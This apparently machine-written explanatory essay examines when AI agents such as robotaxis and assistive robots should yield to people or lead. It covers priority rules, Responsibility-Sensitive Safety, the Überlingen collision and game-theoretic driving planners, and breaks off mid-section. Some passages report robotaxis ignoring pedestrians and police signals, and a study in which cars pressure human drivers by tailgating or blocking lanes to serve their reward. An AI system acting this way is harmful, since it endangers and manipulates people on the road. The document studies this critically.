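# When an AI agent should yield to a human and when it should lead

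## What it means for a machine to yield or to lead

An AI agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a driverless car, a robotic arm that helps a disabled person eat, or a program that does research on someone's computer. These agents share roads, rooms, controls and tasks with people, so every encounter raises the question of who goes first and whose command counts. An agent yields in a particular action when it lets the person act first or lets the person's command prevail. It leads when it acts first or chooses the next step, and the person adapts.

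Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, tested whether Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco would yield to him when he and a car reached a marked crossing at the same time. He would step onto the white stripes, look at the car and wait. Ionescu (2024) reports in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* that the car drove on more than a dozen times. Waymo replied that its cars weigh "signals of pedestrian intent", such as forward motion, and might not stop if the cars alongside don't, according to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*. Fowler countered that California law requires a car to stop for anyone in a crosswalk.

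Fowler and Waymo disagree about right-of-way. The question "who should give way?" can also be about control, initiative or authority, and answering it for one of these settles little about the others.

### Four questions in one

Right-of-way is the claim to pass first when two bodies need the same space. In *Defining interactions*, Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020) describe all road interactions as ways of settling the "order of access" to a shared region. An interaction begins with what they call a space-sharing conflict, in which an observer can reasonably infer that two or more road users intend to occupy the same region at the same time in the near future. The conflict may be obvious to a driver who sees a pedestrian staring at a phone, but not to the pedestrian, who has not seen the car. Yielding is also partly communication. A car that brakes early both makes room and shows that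 it is doing so. Other signals are less clear. In the studies that Markkula and colleagues collected, drivers flashed their headlights sometimes to let someone else pass and sometimes to announce that they would pass first.

Control comes into dispute when two controllers move the same body. For example, someone with weak arms may steer a robotic arm through muscle signals while software steers it too. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) uses the term arbitration for the mechanism that decides "who controls what and when". In one such scheme, the person positions the gripper while the software controls its angle or grip force. In another, the person and the software trade full control at set points in the task. Yielding or leading here depends on how much of each party's command reaches the motors,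 not on who goes first, because neither is trying to get past the other.

Initiative is the power to decide what happens next in a shared task. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) illustrates this with a single agent, whose model and tools stay the same, handling a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the lowest of the paper's five levels, the user plans the work and opens the search engine, and the agent suggests search terms. At the third level, the agent drafts the plan and carries it out, consulting the user along the way. The user can pause it and ask for changes but cannot take over the work. The developer's choice determines who leads, not the agent's skill, since the agent is equally capable in both cases.

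Authority is the standing power to stop, correct or overrule a machine, regardless of who acts first. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) neither drives Waymo's cars nor competes with them for right of way, but it exercised authority over them when it banned them from the state's freeways starting November 11, 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

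Waymo's service shows how much the answers can differ within one system. At Fowler's crossing the cars often took the right-of-way. Initiative also lies mostly with the software. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how a car that meets an odd arrangement of traffic cones may send a question to a remote employee, who can confirm which lane the cones close or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. Waymo maintains that control never leaves the car. According to its *Advice, not control*, remote staff give advice "which the system can decide to use or reject". The safety researcher Philip Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, doubts that a car which has asked for help is really in autonomous mode. His doubt is reasonable, because if the car would otherwise sit still, the employee's answer can determine what happens even though the software does the driving.

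Authority can also pass to someone outside the company. During a shooting described in Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), a police officer climbed into a Waymo car. The officer spent nearly a minute switching off the self-driving system with the company's help and moving the car, then left it in a parking garage. Waymo says the episode took under three minutes.

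### Policies, rewards and estimates

Arguments about yielding lean on a few ideas from game theory and machine learning, and the crossing is enough to explain them.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation a machine may meet. The simulation study *How Do Pedestrians' Perception Change toward Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) includes a simple policy for a car whose path conflicts with a pedestrian's. The car shows a yellow light and yields if the pedestrian reaches the car-wide zone directly in its path. If the pedestrian hesitates or stands still, the car continues at the same speed.

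A reward is a number that scores an outcome. In this invented example, the reward is 2 for passing first, 1 for passing second, 0 if both wait, and −100 for a collision. Each cell below gives the car's reward first and the pedestrian's second.

| | Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian waits |
|---|---|---|
| Car goes | −100, −100 | 2, 1 |
| Car waits | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

A best response is the action that gives a party the highest payoff, given what the other party does. If the pedestrian waits, the car's best response is to go, since 2 is more than 0. If the pedestrian goes, the car's best response is to wait, since 1 is more than −100. The pedestrian faces the same choice in reverse, so there are two stable outcomes, one in which the car goes first and one in which the pedestrian does. The payoffs alone don't determine which one occurs, but a traffic law, a nod, a habit or a bold step forward can.

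The car's software can't predict with certainty what the pedestrian will do, so it has to work with a probability *p* that the pedestrian goes. Going earns the car 2(1 − *p*) − 100*p* on average, and waiting earns it *p*, so going is better only when *p* is below 2/103, or about 2%.

The software gets *p* by starting with an estimate and updating it as it watches the person. Suppose it starts with a 20% chance that a person at the kerb wants to cross, and assumes that anyone who wants to cross will go. Suppose also that in any given second, 80% of people who want to cross step forward, compared with 5% of people who are just standing there. If the person steps forward, the estimate rises to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.04), or 80%. If the person stands still, it falls to 5%, which is still too high for the car to go. After another second of standing still, it falls to about 1%, and the car drives on. Farhadi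 and colleagues describe the same kind of updating in assistive robots, which estimate the user's goal, and warn that the method depends heavily on its starting assumptions.

Fowler took one step and then stopped, which makes this sort of estimate difficult because the two actions support opposite conclusions. Under the law as Fowler reads it, the car doesn't need the estimate. It must stop because a foot is on the crossing. Much of the debate over fixed rules and case-by-case judgement concerns this difference.

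### Why a scale of automation does not answer the question

The habit of grading machines by how much they do alone goes back to research on remotely controlled undersea vehicles and manipulators. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on the subject, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, gave rise to a ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. Many later scales descend from it, including the 0 to 5 grades for driving automation from SAE, the automotive engineers' society. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house AI agents by risk, adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues and ties higher autonomy to stricter controls. A single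 scale works tolerably well for that purpose. But Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected, and in 2012 the US Defense Science Board called such levels "unproductive" as a basis for planning research. Shneiderman (2020) reports both judgements in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* and adds that a single scale from manual to automatic leads designers to believe more automation must mean less human control. Shneiderman would measure the two separately. An airbag has high automation and leaves the human no control, a bicycle is the reverse, and a surgical robot can give the surgeon finer control through more automation. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) also argues for keeping the two separate.

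The scale has a more basic problem when applied to yielding. A level describes a standing arrangement between a machine and its user, whereas yielding happens in a moment and often concerns somebody else. Two cars can both be at SAE level 4, meaning that they drive themselves within set areas and conditions, while one stops for Fowler and the other does not. The scale leaves out the pedestrian. Shneiderman's second dimension does too, since it also measures the control held by the person the machine serves. The levels also combine initiative and authority, which are separate. At level 6 the computer has the initiative, because it picks the step, and the human keeps some authority, because a veto stops it. A designer who wants to change only one of these cannot do so by moving up or down the scale.

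### The people a machine may face

The user is whoever requested the service, which in a robotaxi is the passenger. Feng and colleagues point out that an AI agent's user may be another AI agent, so a request does not always come directly from a person. A bystander, such as Fowler at the crossing, has not requested anything. Fowler had no Waymo account and no button to press, and could rely only on the law and the car's behaviour.

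Police officers, firefighters and other officials may direct a machine that is not theirs. California rules adopted in April 2026 require driverless-car companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and allow local emergency officials to send electronic orders that clear cars from an area (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies must also tell first responders how to get a car off the road, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

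The operator is the company that runs the machine, along with its staff, who can give each machine only limited attention. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or more than 40 cars each. These workers respond to requests and do not watch the cars continuously. The regulator is more distant still. It grants and withdraws permission to operate, and its decisions bind the whole fleet at once. A police officer can serve both functions, directing a car at the roadside and then, since July 2026, filing a notice of noncompliance that the company must answer within 72 hours.

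These people can want incompatible things. A passenger late for a train wants the car to move, a pedestrian has stepped out, and an officer is holding up a hand. Ranking the three is fairly easy on paper, but the car must also recognise them on the street, which is harder. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars in November 2026, partly because they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) sort safety research by whether one person or several delegate a task to one AI system or several, and they question whether the one-to-one case is an adequate model. The pedestrian does not fit neatly into even this wider scheme, having delegated nothing.

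### Five positions

Researchers and designers have defended five principles for deciding when a machine should yield. Some people have worked on several of them, and the principles do not divide the field into rival camps.

One approach is to fix priority in advance, so that everyone can predict who will go first. A second is to let the machine negotiate each encounter by interpreting the other party's movements and sometimes asserting its own claim to go first. When a person and a machine steer the same device, a third approach blends their commands and adjusts how much each counts as the situation changes. A fourth is to give each decision to whichever party is better placed to make it, even if that is the machine. The fifth is that people should keep the authority to stop or correct a machine even when the machine is right.

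These positions differ on four questions, and there is evidence on each. The first is whether people take advantage of machines that always give way. In the table above, a pedestrian does best by going when the car is certain to wait, but real pedestrians may hold back out of politeness or because they doubt the brakes. The second is whether machines can tell whom to yield to, and for how long. The third is whether people want to lead at all, and the fourth is whether teams do better when people lead.

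The last dispute is whether giving way in single actions makes a machine more corrigible, that is, more willing to accept correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. Critch and Krueger suggest that solutions to the safety problems of driverless cars might carry over to much more powerful systems, but they warn that techniques that work today and then fail to generalise could leave people with "a false sense of security".

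## The case for fixed rules of priority

A rule fixed in advance settles which of the crossing game's two stable outcomes occurs. If everyone knows that pedestrians go first at a marked crossing, neither the driver nor the pedestrian has to guess what the other will do. People already rely on such rules at junctions and traffic lights. An inspector can also check whether a car follows a written rule, which is much harder with a judgement that the car's software makes afresh each time. After a collision, investigators can use the rule to work out who was at fault.

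In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, then at the driving-technology company Mobileye, argue that test driving alone can't show that a self-driving car is safe enough. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and the three assume that society will want machines to do a thousand times better. To demonstrate that, a company would need about a billion hours on the road, or 30 billion miles, and it would have to start again after any change to the planning software. Simulation doesn't solve the problem, because people may react to a new driving style in ways that the simulator's builders did not foresee. The three instead propose a set of rules precise enough to support a mathematical proof.

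### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Its five rules are that a car must not hit another from behind, must not cut in recklessly, must treat right-of-way as "given, not taken", must be careful where its view is limited, and must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

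This last rule means that having priority does not entitle a car to drive into someone who ignores it. If a car has a green light but another car, whose light was red, is stuck in the junction, the first car must still brake if it has enough distance. The same applies to pedestrians. They have priority over cars in a typical residential street, while a car has priority over someone waiting at a red pedestrian signal. If that person steps out anyway, the car must stop if it can, although a car that always does so may tempt people to step out. If the person steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible under the model.

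A car without priority must be able to stop before it enters the other party's route. Where pedestrians have priority, the car follows this rule instead of estimating what they intend to do.

The rule against hitting someone from behind shows how the model turns common sense into numbers. It imagines the worst reasonable case. The car in front brakes hard, and the car behind takes a moment to react, speeds up during that moment, and then brakes only moderately. The smallest safe gap between the two cars is

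*d* = *uρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*u* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *v*² / (2*B*)

or zero if the result is negative. Here *d* is the distance in metres from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car. The rear car's speed is *u* and the front car's is *v*. The rear car's response time is *ρ* (the Greek letter rho), and *a* is the most it may accelerate during that time. After that it brakes by at least *b*. The largest braking that it has to expect from the front car is *B*.

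In one example, a car follows another, with both travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond, may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car travels about 7.9 m before braking, reaches 16.5 m/s, and needs another 34.0 m to stop. The front car travels 14.1 m before stopping, which reduces the safe gap to about 27.8 m. Much of that gap comes from assuming that the rear car brakes half as hard as the front one. If the rear car were also certain to brake at 8 m/s², 10.8 m would be enough.

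A gap shorter than *d* counts as dangerous. Once the gap becomes dangerous, the rear car has *ρ* seconds to react, and then it must brake at a rate of at least *b* until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. It may not set off while the gap is still dangerous. The proof is by induction. The car starts at a safe distance, and the braking rule takes it from each safe moment to the next without a crash, so it never hits the car ahead. In heavier traffic, the car works out a limit for each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a computer-checked version of this argument. It models the rules for cars following one another in KeYmaera X, a program for proving theorems about moving systems, and proves that no collision occurs. It then generates Python code from the model in a way that carries the proof over to the code.

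Investigators can use the same definitions to determine who is to blame, by finding the moment when the gap became dangerous and checking which party failed to respond as the rules require.

### What standards bodies and regulators adopted

Standards bodies and regulators have adopted parts of this approach but have not made the formula compulsory. In April 2022 the engineering association IEEE (2022) published IEEE 2846, a standard that lists the minimum assumptions developers must consider when they build a safety model for an automated car. The value of *B* in the formula, which is how hard other people might reasonably brake, is one such assumption. Jack Weast of Intel, Mobileye's parent company, chaired the group for more than two years before stepping down for a new post at Intel, as IEEE (2022) reported that June. The group's eight voting members now include Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia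 but not Mobileye, according to IEEE (2026). In May 2026 IEEE published an amendment covering more scenarios and kinds of road user.

A United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026. Manufacturers must show that their cars drive at least as well as a competent human and comply with traffic rules, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, the text relies on a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The draft states that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision", which is close to the aim of Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model. It sets no numerical requirements and prescribes no technology, so a company could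 build its safety case on that model or on something else. Each country also decides whether to bring the text into its law, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road-safety agency.

Chinese researchers have gone further towards testing conduct rule by rule. They presented UN experts with a method for checking whether automated cars follow the same traffic rules as human drivers, using 398 criteria in simulation, on closed sites and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

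### Ranking rules that conflict

Rules can conflict, so a machine that follows them needs an order of priority. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used on self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. They write each rule as a score, which is zero when the car complies fully and rises as the violation gets worse. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent over the limit, and a rule against hurting people might measure the kinetic energy that a crash transfers to human bodies. The scores let a car that can't avoid breaking a rule break it as little as possible.

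A rulebook is a set of such rules in order of priority. When the order is complete, the car compares two possible outcomes on the highest rule where their scores differ and ignores the rules below it. Suppose an obstacle appears too close for the car to stop. The car can stay in its lane and hit the obstacle, or swerve across a double line into an empty lane. It swerves if "do not collide" ranks above "do not cross the line".

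If there is also an oncoming vehicle in the other lane, both choices end in a collision. Censi and colleagues handle this by splitting the collision rule according to fault. In the table, 1 marks a violation.

| Rule, from highest to lowest | Stay in lane | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| No collision for which the car is at fault | 0 | 1 |
| No collision caused by someone else | 1 | 0 |
| No crossing of the double line | 0 | 1 |

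The first row determines the choice, so the car stays in its lane. Censi and colleagues present this example as capturing the idea behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It also shows a drawback of strict ranking. With these three rules alone, a car would accept a violent crash that someone else caused in order to avoid a light scrape that it caused itself. A designer can prevent that by placing a rule about injury at the top, but somebody has to choose the order. Censi and colleagues would prefer that national regulations, informed by public debate, set it.

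The order doesn't have to rank every pair of rules. In another of their examples, a car must pass an obstacle either by staying in its lane and driving close to it or by crossing the lane boundary to leave more room. If the rulebook doesn't rank clearance against lane-keeping, neither path counts as better, and the engineers may choose. A country that wants one of these rules to take priority can add that ranking without changing the others.

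### A rule that puts the machine first

A fixed rule can give priority to the machine. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, known as TCAS, that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon they will be closest to each other. Above 20,000 feet, it alerts the crew about 48 seconds before that point, and at 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, which tells them to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate, so that if one crew gets "climb" the other gets "descend". The pilots still fly the aircraft, but they should start following the advisory within five seconds, without first asking the air traffic controller.

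On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL cargo Boeing were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, Germany. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reconstructs the accident. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens ten feet apart, with the visual conflict alert and the main telephone system out of service for maintenance. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Tupolev's copilot objected that the system was telling them to climb, and the commander replied, "He is guiding us down." The controller repeated the instruction, then said the other aircraft was to the right, when it was coming from the left. The planes collided 36 seconds after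 the TCAS advisories, killing all 71 people on board.

Each crew was following the rule it had learned. The Tupolev's manual put the controller's instructions above TCAS, while the DHL manual put TCAS first. The recorded altitudes suggest that either rule would have prevented this collision if both crews had followed it. If both had followed the controller, the DHL crew would have stayed level, about 1,100 feet above the descending Tupolev when it reached the collision altitude of 34,890 feet. If both had obeyed TCAS, one would have climbed while the other descended.

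That makes Überlingen strong evidence for having one rule, but it doesn't establish that the rule should favor the machine. German investigators argued that it should, because an advisory appears only after other safeguards, including the controller, have failed to keep two aircraft apart, and by then there may be no time to discuss it. A near-collision over Japan in January 2001 had followed the same pattern as Überlingen. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend while its TCAS advised a climb. The crew followed the controller, the other aircraft descended as its own TCAS advised, and the 747 avoided a collision by diving, which seriously injured nine people.

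The broadcaster DW reported that after the crash, European officials insisted that international rules required pilots to follow the onboard system, while Russian officials said that pilots should weigh both the system and the controller. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), which the European air traffic organisation was already preparing when the collision happened, urged all crews to follow the system's advisories. In October 2002 the German investigators asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, to give advisories explicit priority over controllers. ICAO changed its rules accordingly in November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*.

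Aviation is a favourable case for giving the machine priority. Both aircraft carry the equipment, trained pilots sit at the controls, and the advice concerns only height. A pedestrian at a crossing, by contrast, carries no equipment that could coordinate with the car.

### Duties that already bind machines

Traffic law generally assigns priority by place, signal and direction of travel, and regulators are starting to test whether machines follow these rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) covers automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space. In one test, the examiner tells the car to leave its space just as another vehicle is about to pass, and the car must give way. In another, the two vehicles reach a junction at about the same time, and the car must stop or yield as the right-of-way rules require.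 The approval authority sets the criteria for passing the tests.

An officer's instruction can override the ordinary order of priority. GlobalAutoRegs reports that British officials proposed guidance for the UN regulation under which automated cars must have ways to detect and respond to instructions from "road safety agents". Their examples include orders to pull over, give way or avoid a particular road, given by siren, written sign or audio message. A manufacturer may rely on remote staff or let the officer drive instead of having the car's software handle every instruction. The officer in the Waymo shooting incident drove the car. Even when the duty is clear, a car may fail to recognise when it applies, as Waymo's recall over stopped school buses showed.

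International vehicle rules are less developed for delivery robots, which meet pedestrians on the pavement instead of at a crossing. According to GlobalAutoRegs, UN expert groups reviewing those rules in 2026 concluded only that such robots might need to be considered as a separate category in future.

### When rules run out or people break them

A set of priority rules can look complete and still fail to decide who goes first. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2019) presents the usual right-of-way rules for junctions without signs or lights as an ordered list. If two cars are both inside the junction, the one closer to its exit leads. Otherwise, the one closer to its entrance leads. If that produces a tie and the cars come from adjacent roads, the car on the right leads. If there is still no answer, a car going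 straight leads one that is turning. But if four cars arrive from four directions at the same moment, each has another car on its right, so each must wait and none moves. A further rule could break the tie, but only if all four drivers knew it.

The proofs also depend on how other people behave. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the front car brakes harder than *B*, their argument fails and the cars may crash. In the example above, a front car braking at 10 m/s² instead of 8 would stop almost 3 m sooner, and in the worst case the car behind would hit it. A larger *B* covers more cases but requires larger gaps. If the car ahead could stop instantly, the safe distance would grow from 27.8 m to 41.9 m, which they say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to choose reasonable values. The rule requiring a car to avoid accidents where it can offers some protection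 against people who misbehave, but only when a safe escape exists. In other cases, the car can be blameless under the model even though the injury still happens.

Defenders of fixed rules reply that a rule only has to limit what the machine does, and that a planner (the software that chooses the car's path) can make its own choices within those limits. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets Responsibility-Sensitive Safety as an obligation not to drive aggressively combined with a permission to drive assertively. The permission matters when a car changes lanes. If it could never affect anyone else, it would have to wait for a gap so large that no other driver had to slow down, and in dense traffic it might wait indefinitely. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that standard of care as too cautious. Their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model leaves open how a car chooses its manoeuvres, and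 their own design uses machine learning to pick among them. Another British amendment to the UN guidance proposes similar latitude, under which a car doesn't unreasonably disrupt traffic merely because others have to adjust their speed when it joins from a slip road.

The reply is persuasive on safety, but it gives up some of the predictability that made fixed rules attractive. People know from a limit what a car will not do, but the car may still have many options within that limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that someone standing in a residential street could move only about 50 cm before stopping, assuming a half-second delay and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s². A car that can stay outside a circle of that radius satisfies this part of the model, though few people would feel safe with a car passing so close. At the four-way junction, the safety rules can prevent a collision,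 but one driver still has to move first.

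## The case for negotiating each encounter

When drivers reach a four-way junction at the same moment, one usually creeps forward while the others hold back. Some researchers want machines to settle encounters in much the same way, because people react to what a machine does. A driver may slow down if a car ahead edges towards the lane, or speed up if it hangs back. A machine should therefore choose its move with the likely reaction in mind, which will sometimes mean yielding and sometimes going first.

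### Why a careful robot freezes

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem, which arises when a machine ignores these reactions. A robot crossing a busy room predicts where each person will walk and looks for a path that avoids them all. Its predictions become less certain the further ahead they reach, so the area each person might occupy keeps growing. In a dense enough crowd, these areas block every path, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours.

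*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that better predictions aren't enough to get a robot through a crowd. Even if the robot knew each person's path exactly, a row of people walking shoulder to shoulder would leave it no gap. It would have to go around the whole group, although the people would have let it through. In one cafeteria run, a robot that didn't expect any cooperation hit a wall while trying to get out of the way. People get through crowds because they make a little room for one another.

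Trautman's planner predicts the paths of the robot and the people together. It starts with a Gaussian process for each person, which here is a probability distribution over smooth walking paths. It then links these distributions so that the most likely combinations are those in which everyone steers around everyone else. The robot follows the path predicted for it. A second version allows for several possible destinations, since a diner may be heading for the pizza bar or the soda fountain.

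Trautman tested these planners and some rivals over 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the version with several destinations did about as well as a human steering the robot remotely. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Another, which only reacted to nearby obstacles, was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

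A robot can also reduce freezing without relying on anyone to make room. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where pedestrians are going, identifies the area where the robot would probably get stuck or be in the way, and steers around it early. In difficult scenarios, this reduced the rate of freezing by more than 80% compared with earlier methods. So freezing doesn't by itself prove that robots must negotiate. But steering around a crowd requires free space, which is scarce in places like a packed dining hall.

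### A game of chicken in seconds

Two parties can also get stuck when each waits for the other. The earlier crossing game is a form of the game of chicken. In this invented version, the car and the person meet once and choose at the same moment. Outcomes are scored in seconds of delay, so lower scores are better. Passing first scores 0, yielding scores 2, and a crash counts as 100. Each cell gives the car's score first and the person's second.

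| | Person goes | Person yields |
|---|---|---|
| Car goes | 100, 100 | 0, 2 |
| Car yields | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the person goes with probability *p*, the car loses 100*p* seconds on average by going and always loses 2 seconds by yielding. These losses are equal when *p* is 0.02. The person faces the same losses, so each side going with probability 0.02 is a symmetric Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

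This equilibrium works poorly. In 96% of encounters, both sides yield and are left facing each other. They crash about once in 2,500 encounters, and each loses 2 seconds on average, which is no better than yielding every time. With a more realistic penalty of 10,000 seconds for a crash, both hesitate even more, and each goes only once in 5,000 encounters.

If the person knows that the car always yields, their best reply is always to go, as in the earlier game. The car then loses 2 seconds each time it meets someone, and on a busy street it might not get through at all. Researchers have used a step-by-step version of the game, called Sequential Chicken, to test whether real people do this.

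The two sides lose less time in total if one of them visibly commits first. If the car starts to go and the person sees this in time, the person's best reply is to yield. The car then loses no time and the person loses 2 seconds, for a total of 2 seconds instead of 4. Game theorists call this leader-follower play, or Stackelberg play, in which the leader acts first and expects the follower to choose a best response. The person could lead just as well, and then the car would be delayed instead.

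### Planning around the driver's reply

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) based a driving method on a leader-follower game. Self-driving cars had traditionally predicted where other drivers would go and kept out of their way, which tended to make the cars defensive and hard to read. The new planner accounts for how the car's own movements can change what the other driver does.

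Before the car sets off, the researchers record people driving in a simulator and apply inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. This gives them a formula for the driver's reward, with weights for goals such as keeping up speed and avoiding collisions.

On the road, the car considers a possible manoeuvre *m* over a short period. It uses the formula to calculate the driver's best reply, *r*(*m*). It then works out its own reward, *C*, if it makes that manoeuvre and the driver replies in that way. The aim is to find the manoeuvre for which *C*(*m*, *r*(*m*)) is highest. The car starts with one candidate and improves it gradually, using the slope

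d*C*/d*m* = ∂*C*/∂*m* + (∂*C*/∂*r*) × (d*r*/d*m*)

The first term is the direct effect of changing the manoeuvre, such as reaching a destination sooner. The second is the indirect effect through the driver, who may brake or change lanes in response. A planner that treats other vehicles as moving obstacles leaves out the second term, so it can't predict that edging forward might open a gap. After finding a good plan, the car carries out only the first step, then plans again.

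In a full game, the driver would also plan around the car's plans. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, uses a simpler model because solving the full game would take prohibitive computation and because people "do not solve games in everyday tasks." The method assumes only that drivers can tell what the car is about to do in the next few moments and respond sensibly.

Sadigh reports a test with ten licensed drivers, who used a steering wheel and pedals in a simple two-dimensional simulator. In the comparison runs, the car's reward covered only its own speed and safety. In the others, the researchers added a reward for a particular effect on the human driver. When the car was rewarded for slowing the driver down, it merged in front, and people slowed down. When it was rewarded for moving the driver to one side, it blocked two lanes, and people moved towards the third. When it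 was rewarded for letting the human cross a junction first, it backed up slightly, and significantly more people went ahead. The car calculated these manoeuvres from its reward, without anyone programming them in.

The junction result shows that leading and yielding can go together, since the car made the first move in order to give way. The study shows that a car can influence drivers, but it doesn't show that the influence is good for them. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, an overview of this research, describes the aim as steering people "toward safer outcomes". However, the planner will produce any effect that its designers reward, including holding up a driver for no good reason. Sadigh also acknowledges that the method handles only one human driver at a time and that a simple simulator is very different from real driving.

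A car can also act to learn about another driver. If it can't tell whether the driver in the next lane is paying attention, it can edge towards that lane and see whether the driver reacts. In simulations and a second user study, Sadigh found that a car identified a driver's style significantly more accurately when it chose actions for what they would reveal.

### When the driver can influence the car

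Older planners had the car adapt to whatever people did. In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) argue that the 2016 method makes the opposite mistake. It plans as if people will adapt fully to the car, which can make the car drive too aggressively. Neither approach is really bargaining, because one side only reacts. Three of the four researchers who developed the 2016 method also co-wrote this paper.

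Fisac and colleagues divide the planning into two levels. The strategic level covers the next five seconds in half-second steps, using a simplified model of how the vehicles move. In each step the car acts and the driver responds, and the car's next action depends on the resulting situation, so the driver can influence the car too. The computer works backwards from the end of the five seconds to calculate the value of each situation for the car.

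The tactical level plans steering and acceleration for the next half second, using a detailed model of the vehicles. It scores each plan by what happens during that half second plus the strategic value of the situation at the end. Without this value, a car that plans only half a second ahead might pull into a position that looks fine at first but leads to trouble two seconds later.

The strategic level also allows for mistakes by the driver. It uses a "noisily rational" model, in which the probability of each action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of that action's value to the driver. If yielding is worth 1 unit more than going, the driver yields about 73% of the time, and if it is worth 3 units more, about 95% of the time. The driver usually makes the better choice, and is less likely to make a mistake when the difference in value is larger.

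In one simulation, the automated car comes up behind a slower driver in the left lane. It first moves closer, which puts pressure on the driver to change lanes and let it pass. Some people would call this tailgating. If the driver stays put, the car changes lanes and overtakes. Fisac and colleagues, who had rewarded the car for getting ahead of the human, point out that playing the game well doesn't make a car aggressive, because its behaviour depends on the reward designers give it. Their defence is sound, but it leaves designers to decide how much other people's interests should count.

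### How much other people's interests count

Drivers differ in how much they care about one another. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, measure this with social value orientation, a concept from social psychology. It represents a driver's attitude as an angle, *φ* (the Greek letter phi), in the formula

*U* = *S* cos *φ* + *O* sin *φ*

where *S* is the driver's own reward, *O* is the other driver's reward, and *U* is the total that the driver tries to make as large as possible. At 0° only the driver's own reward counts. At 45° both count equally, and at 90° only the other person's does.

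Suppose letting a car merge would delay a driver by 2 seconds and save the merging car 6, and that refusing scores zero. At 0°, letting the car in scores −2, so the driver refuses. At 45°, it scores 0.71 × (−2 + 6), or about 2.8, so the driver lets the car in. In this example, the decision changes at about 18°.

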